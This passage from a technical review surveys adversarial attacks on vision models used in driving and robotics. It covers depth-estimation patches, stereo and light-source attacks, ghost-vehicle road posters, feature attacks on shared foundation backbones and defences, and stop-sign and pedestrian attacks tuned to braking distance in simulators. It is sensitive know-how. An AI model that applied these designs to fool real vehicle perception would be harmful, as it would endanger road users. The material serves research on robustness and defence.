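|---|---|---|---|---|
| APARATE | KITTI photographs, nearby objects | 0.55 on a 0–1 scale | 99% | 0.1 on that scale |
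| Shape-varying patch | Digital images | 19.2 m | 98% | 0.01 in the depth output |
| Whole-car pattern | CARLA simulator | 12.8 m | 50% | 10 m |
| Whole-car pattern | Printed, on a 1:24 scale car | 10.2–10.7 m | 40–42% | 10 m |
| Shape-varying patch | Printed, car 7 m away | over 7 m | not given | – |

The thresholds explain part of the difference between 99% and 50%. A pixel whose estimated depth shifts by 9 metres doesn't count as affected in the whole-car tests, while a tiny shift counts in the shape-varying ones. When Zheng and colleagues retrained APARATE and spread its pattern over a simulated car, it caused an average error of 6.9 metres and affected 27% of the car by their measure. However, the pattern wasn't designed to be used this way, so the comparison favours their own attack.

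APARATE's scores are also hard to convert to metres. Guesmi and colleagues assume a camera range of 100 metres and treat 0.55 as a 55% change in distance, so a car 20 metres away would appear to be 31 metres away. But the scale measures disparity, which falls as distance rises and isn't proportional to it, so their claim of an average error above 14 metres is at best a rough illustration.

Printing reduced the errors, though they remained large. Zhao, Li and colleagues say their printed patches work less well in strong light, rain, snow and poor visibility. The distances in metres for the 1:24 model car, which is about 20 centimetres long, are the network's estimates from a photograph of the model. The test shows that the pattern still works after it is printed and photographed with a phone, but not how far away a real car would seem to be.

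The success of these attacks depends a great deal on the choice of network. Most of the experiments attacked Monodepth2 and two similar networks. A fourth network, Robustdepth, resisted much better. The whole-car pattern caused an average error of only 2.2 metres on it and affected 3% of the car. Robustdepth's training included simulated bad weather but no attacks.

At 30 mph, a car covers 18 metres in about 1.3 seconds, so an error of that size could leave a driver or driving system too little time to react. But the error comes from one model's estimate for one object, and none of these single-camera experiments tested whether a vehicle would fail to brake.

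### Depth from two cameras

Many robots and some vehicles use a second camera. A stereo system finds the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which its position differs between them. Geometry then gives the distance:

Z = f · B / d

B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity. With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras 0.54 metres apart, the disparity is 38.9 pixels for a point 10 metres away and 19.4 pixels for a point 20 metres away.

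A physical attack on stereo depth estimation is harder than editing the two images separately, which can remove the true match between them. A pattern painted on a car appears in both images with the correct disparity, so the true match is always available and the attacker has to make the network choose a false one.

Repetition can create false matches. If a pattern repeats every 10 pixels, a point with a true disparity of 38.9 pixels also looks like a good match at 28.9 and 18.9, which correspond to distances of 13.5 and 20.6 metres. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that plain repetition in a patch wasn't enough. The network RAFT-Stereo estimated the distance to such a patch as 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. Adding regular gaps between the repeated elements in both directions raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. The effect was weaker at close range, so they optimised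 the gaps and the texture together. They report that the resulting patch also fooled an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera, in real conditions.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*, attacked stereo depth estimation with a pattern covering an entire car. Earlier researchers had designed patches as if the right image were a shifted copy of the left. This team rendered the car separately from each camera's position, so the pattern had to work with the disparities a real car would produce. They wanted the car's estimated depth to match its surroundings. Since the road behind the bottom of a car is usually much closer than the scene behind its roof, they set separate target depths for the lower and upper parts.

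The researchers tested five stereo networks in CARLA. With ordinary paint, 57% to 79% of the car's pixels had depths clearly different from the background, compared with 6% to 8% with the adversarial pattern. When the researchers used the left camera's viewpoint for both cameras during optimisation, 67% of the pixels stood out from the background, so almost all of the effect depended on modelling each camera's viewpoint correctly.

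A pattern optimised for one network, PSMNet, also worked on others. It left 9% of the car's pixels distinct on GA-Net, which has a similar design, and 13% on RAFT-Stereo, which has a different one. When the pattern was printed and tested on a 1:30 scale car photographed by two phones, it left 7% to 10% of the pixels distinct, compared with 40% to 56% for ordinary paint.

Zhao, Huai and colleagues also fed the results into Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The simulated vehicle hit the patterned car in 62% to 76% of runs, depending on the stereo network, but never hit the ordinary one. Two earlier stereo attacks caused collisions in 4% to 17% of runs. The attack succeeded at the system level, but the test was simulated, used scenes that the researchers selected, and gave the attacker full access to the stereo network.

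In *DoubleStar* (2022), Zhou, Yan and colleagues attacked a drone's stereo camera with two light sources instead of a computed pattern. If one light dominates the left image and the other dominates the right, the system can match them as though they were a single object and detect an obstacle that isn't there. The researchers created false obstacles at distances of up to 15 metres at night and 8 metres in daylight, and made a commercial drone stop suddenly or drift off course. The attack didn't need the gradient of any network.

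### Ghost vehicles on the road

A camera-based 3D detector must locate objects in metres, so it needs some estimate of depth even if it never outputs a depth map. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tried to make such detectors report a vehicle where there was only a flat poster on the road. Their attack, AdvRoad, produces posters that look like road surface, so that drivers are less likely to notice them.

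They tested three detectors, each with two backbones, on nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes from six cameras. The posters measured 2 by 4 metres and lay 7 to 10 metres from the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The table also includes results for a flat photograph of a real vehicle and for an earlier, conspicuous type of poster called AdvPoster.

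| Detector and backbone | No poster | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad | AdvPoster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet, ResNet-50 | 1.5% | 30.4% | 62.6% | 91.0% |
| BEVDet, Swin-T | 1.2% | 25.7% | 60.2% | 91.8% |
| BEVDet4D, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 86.9% |
| BEVDet4D, Swin-T | 1.2% | 23.4% | 39.1% | 92.7% |
| BEVFormer, ResNet-50 | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% | 82.6% |
| BEVFormer, Swin-T | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% | 83.9% |

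On one detector, a plain photograph of a vehicle worked nearly as well as AdvRoad. These detectors evidently can't always tell a picture lying on the road from an object standing on it.

AdvRoad's figures are for posters that the attacker has tuned to the particular scene. Without tuning, its success rate on BEVDet with a ResNet-50 fell from 62.6% to 23.4%. AdvPoster uses one design for every scene and does better, but it is easier to defend against. After the researchers briefly trained the detectors on examples of each poster type, AdvPoster succeeded less than 2% of the time and AdvRoad about 20%.

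For the physical test, Wang and colleagues trained a detector for their own camera and printed one poster on cheap banner fabric. The detector reported a vehicle that wasn't there in 49% of frames in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. Wrinkling the poster or covering part of it reduced the attack's success less than poor light did, to 40% and 44% respectively.

The researchers didn't connect the detector to a vehicle. They point out that driving software is likely to filter out an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise. At 30 mph, a car crosses the zone between 7 and 10 metres from the poster in 0.22 seconds, or four to five frames at 20 frames a second. If the detector detects the ghost in half of them, the attack would work only if the software reacted to two or three detections. Slower traffic would give the attack more time.

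The posters transferred best between detectors that handle depth the same way. BEVDet and BEVDet4D estimate a depth for every pixel and use it to place image features on an overhead map. BEVFormer builds its map without these depth estimates. Posters made for one model in the BEVDet family succeeded at least 8.5% of the time on the others, while those made for BEVFormer succeeded as little as 2.4% of the time on BEVDet models, barely above the rate with no poster. Wang and colleagues suggest that explicit depth estimation leads the posters to exploit different features.

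That explanation is plausible, but BEVDet and BEVDet4D also share much of their other design. The backbone also mattered, as it does in attacks on several tasks at once. Posters made for BEVDet with a Swin-T backbone succeeded 25.5% of the time on BEVDet4D when it used the same backbone and 10.5% when it used a ResNet-50.

### Which products rely on camera depth

Attack papers cite Tesla most often as an example. Guesmi and colleagues cite two Tesla talks to support their statement that its production Autopilot system includes monocular depth estimation. Zheng and colleagues cite the same talks but say only that the company has been exploring this. The talks are evidence that Tesla has worked on learned depth, but they don't establish how much its current software relies on a depth map when deciding to brake. Guesmi and colleagues also name Toyota and Huawei, but for both they cite research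 papers rather than product descriptions.

Other sensors matter at least as much. Tesla announced in 2021 that new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America would no longer have radar, which left cameras as their main way of measuring the distance to traffic ahead. Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi, by contrast, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, according to the company's 2024 description. A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, so a pattern that makes a car vanish from a camera's depth map leaves the lidar's measurement largely unaffected. A lidar would also measure a poster lying on the road as flat. Whether the vehicle then brakes correctly depends on how its software resolves the disagreement between the sensors.

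## One perturbation against several tasks that share a backbone

A vehicle or robot can check one output computed from a camera image against another, for example by checking whether an object in the segmentation map also appears in the depth map. This helps only if the two outputs rarely fail together, and they are more likely to fail together when one network computes the features for both.

Developers used to train a separate network for each task. Now they often download one public backbone, freeze it, and train a small part called a head for each task. *DINOv3*, with its backbone frozen, matched or beat the best existing systems in tasks including object detection, segmentation and relative depth estimation. *Benchmarking DINOv3 for Multi-Task Stroke Analysis on Non-Contrast CT* (2025) used the same approach to classify and segment brain scans.

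Sharing a backbone saves many parameters and much computation. The small version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, has 21 million parameters and produces 384 features for each part of an image. A linear classifier for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC adds only 384 × 20 = 7,680 weights. A device that runs several tasks also computes the features only once per image.

If three heads g₁, g₂ and g₃ share a frozen public backbone f, their outputs are g₁(f(x)), g₂(f(x)) and g₃(f(x)). An attacker who changes f(x) changes the input to all three heads, and can download f even if the heads are secret. Xie and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect in 2017, when perturbations partly transferred between a detector and a segmentation network that had the same type of backbone but with different weights.

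### Moving the features without knowing the task

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked the features directly. They compared the features z of the altered image with the features z₀ of the original by cosine similarity:

cos(z, z₀) = z · z₀ / (‖z‖ ‖z₀‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The attacker uses PGD to minimize this value. The formula does not depend on a label, a head or a task.

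The researchers first subtract the average features of a set of training images. Suppose two images have the features (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 99/101, or 0.98, because they share the large first value. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a similarity of −1. In practice, this step strengthened the attack only a little, lowering accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2% for the MAE backbone and from 0.4% to 0.2% for DINOv2.

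DINOv2 is a transformer with one token for each small square patch of the image and a class token that summarises the whole image. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token, the patch tokens or both. They set every attack to a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, or a root mean square change of 2.55 brightness levels. They saved the altered images as ordinary image files before testing, so the attack survives rounding to whole brightness levels.

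The table gives classification accuracy and segmentation mIoU on PASCAL VOC for the small DINOv2, with relative efficiency in brackets.

| Target of the attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
| Patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |
| Classification output | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
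| Segmentation output | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |

Relative efficiency compares the damage with that of an attack designed for the task:

η = 100 × (score under this attack − clean score) / (score under the task's own attack − clean score)

For the patch-token attack on segmentation, this is 100 × (11.6 − 81.4) / (9.2 − 81.4), or about 97%. The attacker therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing the task. On the next larger DINOv2, the patch-token attack reached 102%, because it reduced mIoU to 7.5, while the attack designed for segmentation reduced it to 8.9. The task's own attack evidently isn't the strongest possible one, so the percentage can exceed 100.

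Attacks designed for one task also damaged the other, but not equally. The segmentation attack left classification accuracy at 40.6%, while the classification attack cut segmentation mIoU from 81.4 to 19.8. The drop in mIoU may overstate the practical damage, because in most of the examples that Pulfer and colleagues show, the classification attack changed the object's label but left its outline nearly intact. If every pixel of a bus becomes "train", the IoU for "bus" is zero, but a vehicle that only needs to avoid large objects could still use the map.

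Attacks worked best on the last layer, whose tokens go to the heads, and worst in the middle of the network. An attack on the class token left classification accuracy at 7.5% when aimed at the last of the twelve layers, 91.1% at the sixth and 27.1% at the third. Pulfer and colleagues have no explanation for this.

The attack also worked on tasks with very different outputs. In image retrieval, which ranks photographs by similarity to a query, the average precision on easy queries fell from 82.1 to 0.6. PaliGemma, which answers questions about images, combines a vision backbone with a much larger language model. Images altered using only the vision backbone reduced PaliGemma's accuracy on counting questions from 72.5% to 38.7%. It captioned an altered photograph of three dogs by a fire hydrant as a cat eating a dead mouse. Promptable segmentation models such as SAM are vulnerable in the same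 way. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) tests how attacks on SAM's encoder affect models built on it, including one that maps roads.

These attacks push the features far from the original in any direction, so the attacker doesn't choose which wrong answer the model gives. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) introduces a version that aims at a chosen target without access to the task or its data, and reports success on backbones trained with ten different methods.

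### Disrupting attention

In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked the attention weights inside the backbone as well as its final features. For each token, their attack multiplies the clean and altered weights position by position, adds up the products, and makes the sum as small as possible. In the earlier example, a token on a van gets 84%, 11% and 4% of its information from three places. While the weights are unchanged, the sum is 0.84² + 0.11² + 0.04², or 0.72. If the attack shifts all the attention to the third place, which originally mattered least, the sum falls to 0.04.

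*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler attack that moves the features as far as possible from their original values. The table compares results from both papers. The depth errors are in metres, for the indoor scenes of NYUv2, and the mIoU scores are for ADE20K. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255 and targeted DINOv2 backbones. DepthPGD has access to the depth head, and SegPGD has access to the segmentation head.

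| Attack | Depth error, small | Depth error, base | mIoU, small | mIoU, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.46 | 42 | 45 |
| Features (Kowalczuk and colleagues) | 1.54 | 1.29 | 1 | 0 |
| Features (Silva and colleagues) | 1.44 | 1.07 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Attention | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Attention and features | 1.46 | 1.34 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| DepthPGD or SegPGD | 2.60 | 2.74 | 1 | 1 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that attention is the better target for tasks that depend on spatial detail. The comparison with their own feature attack supports this, but the earlier feature attack did about as well as the attention attack, using 20 steps instead of 250. The evidence is better for image captioning, where the attention attack reduced a standard score from 1.29 to 0.08 and the feature attack reduced it to 0.19. For classification, the feature attack did better, with a success rate of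 97.9% on one backbone, compared with 86.4% for the attention attack.

These attacks are less effective against depth estimation than against segmentation. By Pulfer and colleagues' formula, the attention attack's relative efficiency for depth is 100 × (1.50 − 0.49) / (2.60 − 0.49), or 48%, on the small backbone and 39% on the larger one. Part of the reason may be that an attacker with access to the head can keep increasing a depth error, whereas a label is only right or wrong. The resulting average error of about 1.5 metres is still severe in a room.

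### How much the attacker has to know

All the results so far assume that the attacker has the exact backbone. Perturbations computed on a different backbone usually have little effect. Silva and colleagues computed perturbations on CLIP, a backbone trained on images and their captions, and tried them on three other models that match images to text. The attack that defeated CLIP on about 99% of images succeeded on only 2.4% to 6.4% against the others.

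Pulfer and colleagues also found that transfer was weak and inconsistent at 40 decibels, even between different sizes of the same backbone. Transfer improved greatly when they allowed larger changes, with a root mean square of about 6.4 levels, and used a better optimiser. DINOv2's accuracy was about 90% on clean images and 85.5% under perturbations computed with plain PGD on another backbone, iBOT. It fell to 39.2% with Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), which averages the gradient over copies of the image with randomly transformed blocks. For MSN, a third backbone, accuracy was 75.1% with PGD and 17.9% with SIA. Weak transfer therefore results partly from small budgets and simple attacks.

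An attacker who has the right backbone may still fail by only shifting its features if the head makes a subtle distinction. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images. On a detector built on CLIP, a plain feature attack succeeded on 50% of the images that the detector had classified correctly. They then trained their own head on real and generated images and used it to choose the direction of the attack. This raised the success rate to 100%, or 98.5% with only 200 training images. Success fell to 70% when their training images and image processing both differed from the detector's.

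The same method succeeded on only 56% of images against a detector built on DINOv2, and on 8% to 10% when the perturbation came from another backbone. Musso and colleagues attribute this to the stability of DINOv2's features. That explanation is doubtful, because their attack with full access to the detector also succeeded on only 62% of images. Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced the accuracy of DINOv2 classifiers to 0% with the same perturbation budget and 20 steps instead of 14. The tasks differ, but the low success rates seem at least as likely to come from a weak attack as from a robust backbone.

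A developer can also change the backbone after downloading it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights in place and adds a small trainable correction to some of them. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction is the product of two thin matrices with 12,288 entries in total, about 2% of the original 589,824. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on the public DINOv2 and tested them on adapted copies. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% with the frozen backbone, 10.4% after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. Results were similar for two other backbones, whose accuracy under attack was 87.3% and 84.5% after full fine-tuning.

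Full fine-tuning protects the model only because the public copy no longer matches the model in use. It doesn't make the model robust, since an attacker who obtained the new weights could presumably attack those instead. It also gives up the main advantage of sharing a backbone, because each task's fine-tuned copy has to be stored and run separately.

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, partly disagree with Pulfer and colleagues. They attacked classifiers built on 21 public backbones and found that full fine-tuning greatly weakened attacks computed on a substitute classifier. But they report that a direct attack on the backbone's features stayed highly effective however the developer had tuned the model. Most of their backbones were older convolutional networks, whereas Pulfer and colleagues used transformers,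 which may explain the conflict.

### Defending the shared part

Strengthening a shared backbone once might protect every task that uses it. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this with an adversarially fine-tuned version of the original DINO backbone. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 1% to 73% under the feature attack, but only from 0% to 2% under PGD aimed at the classifier's output. Depth estimation showed the same pattern, with the error under DepthPGD falling only from 1.79 to 1.71 metres. The fine-tuning also lowered mIoU on clean Cityscapes images from 45 to 36.

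In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) combine two adversarially fine-tuned backbones with a third trained only on clean local data, and rely more on whichever is more confident. This avoids most of the loss of accuracy on clean images. They tested the method only on classification, against attackers who work from the public backbone.

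Another defense is to alter the image before it reaches the backbone. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping the image makes their attack ineffective. In later tests by the same Geneva group, a horizontal flip raised retrieval precision under PGD from 0.5 to 82.0. Under SIA, which includes flips and resizing in its random transformations, the flip raised precision only to 4.0. Flipping therefore works against the simple attack but not against feature attacks in general.

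Those tests come from *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026), which proposes Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old printing technique, as a defence. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few brightness levels and passes the rounding errors on to neighbouring pixels. With three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), a value of 0.4 becomes 0.5, and the method subtracts a total of 0.1 from the neighbours it hasn't yet processed. This keeps the average brightness about the same but disrupts the fine pattern of the perturbation. A blur then smooths out the dots that dithering leaves.

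The table shows the small DINOv2's scores on clean images and under SIA with a budget of 3/255. The attacks on classification, segmentation and depth used each task's own loss, while the attack on retrieval used the features. Diffusion denoising adds noise to the image, then removes it with an image generator.

| Step before the backbone | Classification | Segmentation | Depth error | Retrieval |
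|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 → 0.4 | 79.3 → 21.3 | 0.55 → 4.11 | 84.5 → 0.6 |
| Blur alone | 90.8 → 69.7 | 71.2 → 57.5 | 0.68 → 0.92 | 82.1 → 75.1 |
| Diffusion denoising | 80.6 → 79.4 | 61.3 → 61.5 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 62.0 → 58.2 |
| Dithering (3 levels) and blur | 90.8 → 79.6 | 72.1 → 64.6 | 0.68 → 0.80 | 77.1 → 71.7 |

Blur provides most of the protection. Dithering adds ten points in classification under attack and seven in segmentation, but makes retrieval slightly worse. The defence also raised PaliGemma's accuracy on counting questions under attack from 32.4% to 52.1%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 72.7% to 56.8%.

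Belousov and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the dithering. The attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, which is the usual way to get past it. Classification accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 77.3%, and the segmentation score from 64.6 to 63.2. They conclude that the defence holds up even in the worst case.

The test was probably too weak to support that conclusion. As described, the informed attack approximates the dithering but leaves out the blur, which would be easy to include because its gradient can be computed exactly. Without blur, the informed attack did more damage, reducing accuracy from 75.2% to 69.3% with three levels and from 55.4% to 45.9% with four. On depth estimation with dithering and blur, it caused a slightly smaller error than the uninformed attack, 0.79 metres against 0.80, although an informed attacker could always use the uninformed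 attack instead. An attack computed through both the dithering and the blur could well lower the 77.3% much further, just as a better attack undid most of the benefit of random blurring in Arnab and colleagues' tests.

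## Stop signs in simulation: from a fooled detector to a driving error

Researchers have studied the altered stop sign more than any other physical attack meant to hide an object from a car. Its intended failure is easy to define, since the car either crosses the stop line or doesn't, so it is a good case for testing whether fooling a detector leads to a driving error.

### The altered sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti on a real stop sign. They had trained a classifier on 17 common American signs, and they designed the stickers to make it label the stop sign "Speed Limit 45". It did so in all 15 photographs taken from fixed positions 5 to 40 feet away, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video shot from a car moving at up to 20 mph. It labelled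 an unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

The researchers cropped each image by hand, so the classifier never had to find the sign. With rougher, partly random crops, the classifier labelled only 70% of images as the speed limit sign, but it still mislabelled 90% overall.

A car first needs a detector to find the sign. Within months, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) used data shared by Eykholt's team to support the claim in its title. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then designed new stickers against the detector YOLO v2. A single box is enough to reveal the sign, so the attack lowers the highest "stop sign" probability among all 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 boxes that the detector considers. Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign in 63.5% of frames and a full-size adversarial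 poster of a stop sign in 72.5%. Faster R-CNN, which the attack wasn't designed for, missed them in 18.9% and 40.2%.

Those videos began 30 feet, or about 9 metres, from the sign. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) and a hard 6 m/s², that is 10.4 metres. A car at that speed would already have to be braking when the first frame was recorded, so the experiment says little about whether it would have stopped. Eykholt and colleagues left the effect on a full control system as an open question.

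### From video frames to a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues took up that question five years later in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023). They tested the 2018 stickers on YOLO v2. They also tested two later attacks, which they call SIB and FTE, on YOLO v3, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. None of the original teams could supply source code, so Wang's team rebuilt two of the attacks and used the third team's own sign images. Their version of the 2018 stickers hid the sign in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the original 63.5%.

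They printed the signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided these distances into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range, using at least 400 frames for each rate.

The researchers then used the measured rates in a driving simulator. The simulator stores the stop sign's position, so it can give the driving software a correct detection in every frame. The researchers deleted some of these detections at random to match the rates. If an attack had succeeded in 60% of the frames filmed at 15 to 20 metres, each detection in that stretch had a 60% chance of being deleted. The remaining detections went to a tracker, then to a planner from Baidu's Apollo software and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car approached the sign at 25,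 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed, from varying starting positions.

None of the attacks made the car cross the stop line. The table shows how often three of the detectors found the sign on the approach.

| Detector | Sign | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Unaltered | 100% | 71.3% | 31.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLO v2 | 2018 stickers | 90.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
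| YOLO v3 | Unaltered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80.1% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| YOLO v3 | SIB | 100% | 100% | 90.4% | 38.2% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | Unaltered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| YOLO v5 | FTE | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 88.2% | 48.4% | 3.9% |

Braking hard from 30 mph takes about 15 metres, so the car has to detect the sign before it gets that close. It can miss the sign in some frames, because the tracker starts a track after several detections in a row and deletes it only after several misses in a row. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tested, the tracker needed three detections to start a track and five misses to delete it.

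Under the SIB attack, YOLO v3 still detects the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. At 20 frames a second, a car doing 30 mph crosses that stretch in about seven frames. If detections are independent from frame to frame, the chance of three in a row among those seven is 97%. Once the track exists, the chance of missing the sign in all of the next five frames is below 1 in 100,000. The attack is more effective between 20 and 25 metres, where it halves the detection rate, but at 30 mph the car doesn't need to detect the sign that far away.

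The highest component-level success rate was 71.2%, for the 2018 stickers on YOLO v2, but this plain average over the nine stretches overstates the stickers' effect. YOLO v2 never detected even the unaltered sign from beyond 20 metres, yet each of those five distant stretches counts as a success rate of about 100%. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign would get 66.4%. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the stickered sign slightly more often than the clean one. The contrast between 71.2% and zero violations therefore comes partly from the tracker and partly from a score that mostly reflects YOLO v2's failure to detect distant signs.

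The other component-level averages were 53.1% and 53.3% for the two attacks on YOLO v3, 41.0% for YOLO v5 and 5.2% for Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN figure may be low because the attack was poorly matched to the particular pretrained network, rather than because the design is robust.

A car with a weak detector can also run stop signs without any attack, so Wang and colleagues count violations only where the car reliably stops for an unaltered sign. Their later results leave out YOLO v2 above 25 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph for this reason.

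### Attacks designed around the braking distance

The same paper argues that the earlier attacks failed because their designers had optimised for the wrong views of the sign.

Those designers had averaged over the sign's size in the image as if every size were equally common. But size is inversely proportional to distance, so the sign looks small for most of the approach. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide grows from 18 to 36 pixels as the car drives from 30 metres away to 15, then from 36 to 108 pixels over the next 10 metres. At constant speed, the sign appears at about size s for a time proportional to 1/s². The earlier attacks also gave weight to views from inside the braking distance, where hiding the sign no longer makes a difference.

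The redesigned attack, SysAdv, weights each size of the stop sign in the image by how long the car sees the sign at that size. It concentrates on the distances from which the car could still stop if it detected the sign. The table gives the share of ten runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
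| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Together, the two changes produced an average rise of about 70 percentage points. The weighting alone produced 20 points, and the choice of distances alone produced 28. The 10% at 25 mph required an additional adjustment to the pattern, without which the car always stopped.

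The attack worked better on faster cars, which have to detect the sign from farther away. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to stop, and the redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLO v5 in at least 93% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph the car can start braking as late as about 10 metres from the sign, and the same pattern hid the sign in only 4.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

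Gentler braking has the same effect as higher speed. The stopping distances in the main experiment correspond to braking at 6 m/s², which Wang and colleagues treat as a vehicle's maximum. At a more comfortable 3.4 m/s², stopping from 35 mph takes 36 metres instead of 20. The original FTE attack then caused violations in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker's settings. Some of these might have happened without the attack, because YOLO v5 finds even an unaltered sign in only a quarter of frames at 35 to 40 metres. Still, the result of zero violations depends on the car braking as hard as it can.

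Attacks on pedestrian detection are a bigger exception. An older attack uses a patterned T-shirt to hide its wearer from a detector. In the same simulation, again with no redesign, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, ranging from none with YOLO v5 at 25 mph to all with YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph. The shirt hid people from YOLO v2 in at least 86% of frames between 15 and 35 metres, the range in which the braking decision has to be made. The redesign raised the average collision rate to 82%. The paper's abstract says that none of the representative earlier attacks had any system-level effect, but its results support this only for stop signs with hard braking.

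### What the simulation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the detector's misses are independent between frames. In real video, glare or an awkward angle can last for many frames, so misses tend to cluster.

Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames. If misses are independent, nearly every approach contains three detections in a row. But the detection rate would also be 90% if the detector saw the sign throughout nine approaches and never saw it on the tenth, when the car would drive over the line. Clustering can also help the car. At a detection rate of 38%, the chance of three detections in a row within seven frames is only 19% if frames are independent, but 38% if the detector sees the sign in either every frame of an approach or none.

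An average for each 5-metre stretch can't distinguish these cases. Someone could distinguish them by feeding the sequence of hits and misses recorded in the videos into the simulator, instead of drawing new ones at random. Until then, the zeros for the original attacks probably understate the risk slightly, because clustered misses are most dangerous where the average detection rate is high.

Ten runs per condition is also a small sample. If none of the ten runs has a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

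Other assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker had full access to the detector, the filming was done on sunny days, and the simulated car had no lidar and no map that listed stop signs. The car also stored a sign only as long as the tracker did, while some commercial cars store it for longer. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could more easily knock it down, and Wang and colleagues say that the effect on real driving systems remains unclear.

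### Forced stops and forced turns

The simulated car in these tests was modular, with separate components to detect the sign, track it, and plan the stop. An end-to-end driving model uses a single network to turn camera images into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking. Such a model may have no tracker maintaining a list of detected objects, so a pattern that changes the network's output for one second might change the driving for that second.

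Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested this on three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator. All three agents rely on camera images, and their code was left unchanged. The researchers computed adversarial patches with access to each agent's network but without knowledge of the software around it, then placed the patches in the simulated scene.

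The patches meant to stop the car worked on all three agents. The researchers repeated the test three times with TCP, and the car stopped each time. It did not stop for a patch of random noise, or for one optimised without accounting for the simulator's lighting and the camera's limited resolution.

Changing the cars' steering was much harder. The researchers tried to make TCP and NEAT drive into the opposing lane on a straight road and drive past a right turn. They didn't try this on Rails. The patches changed the networks' planned direction, but the cars stayed on course.

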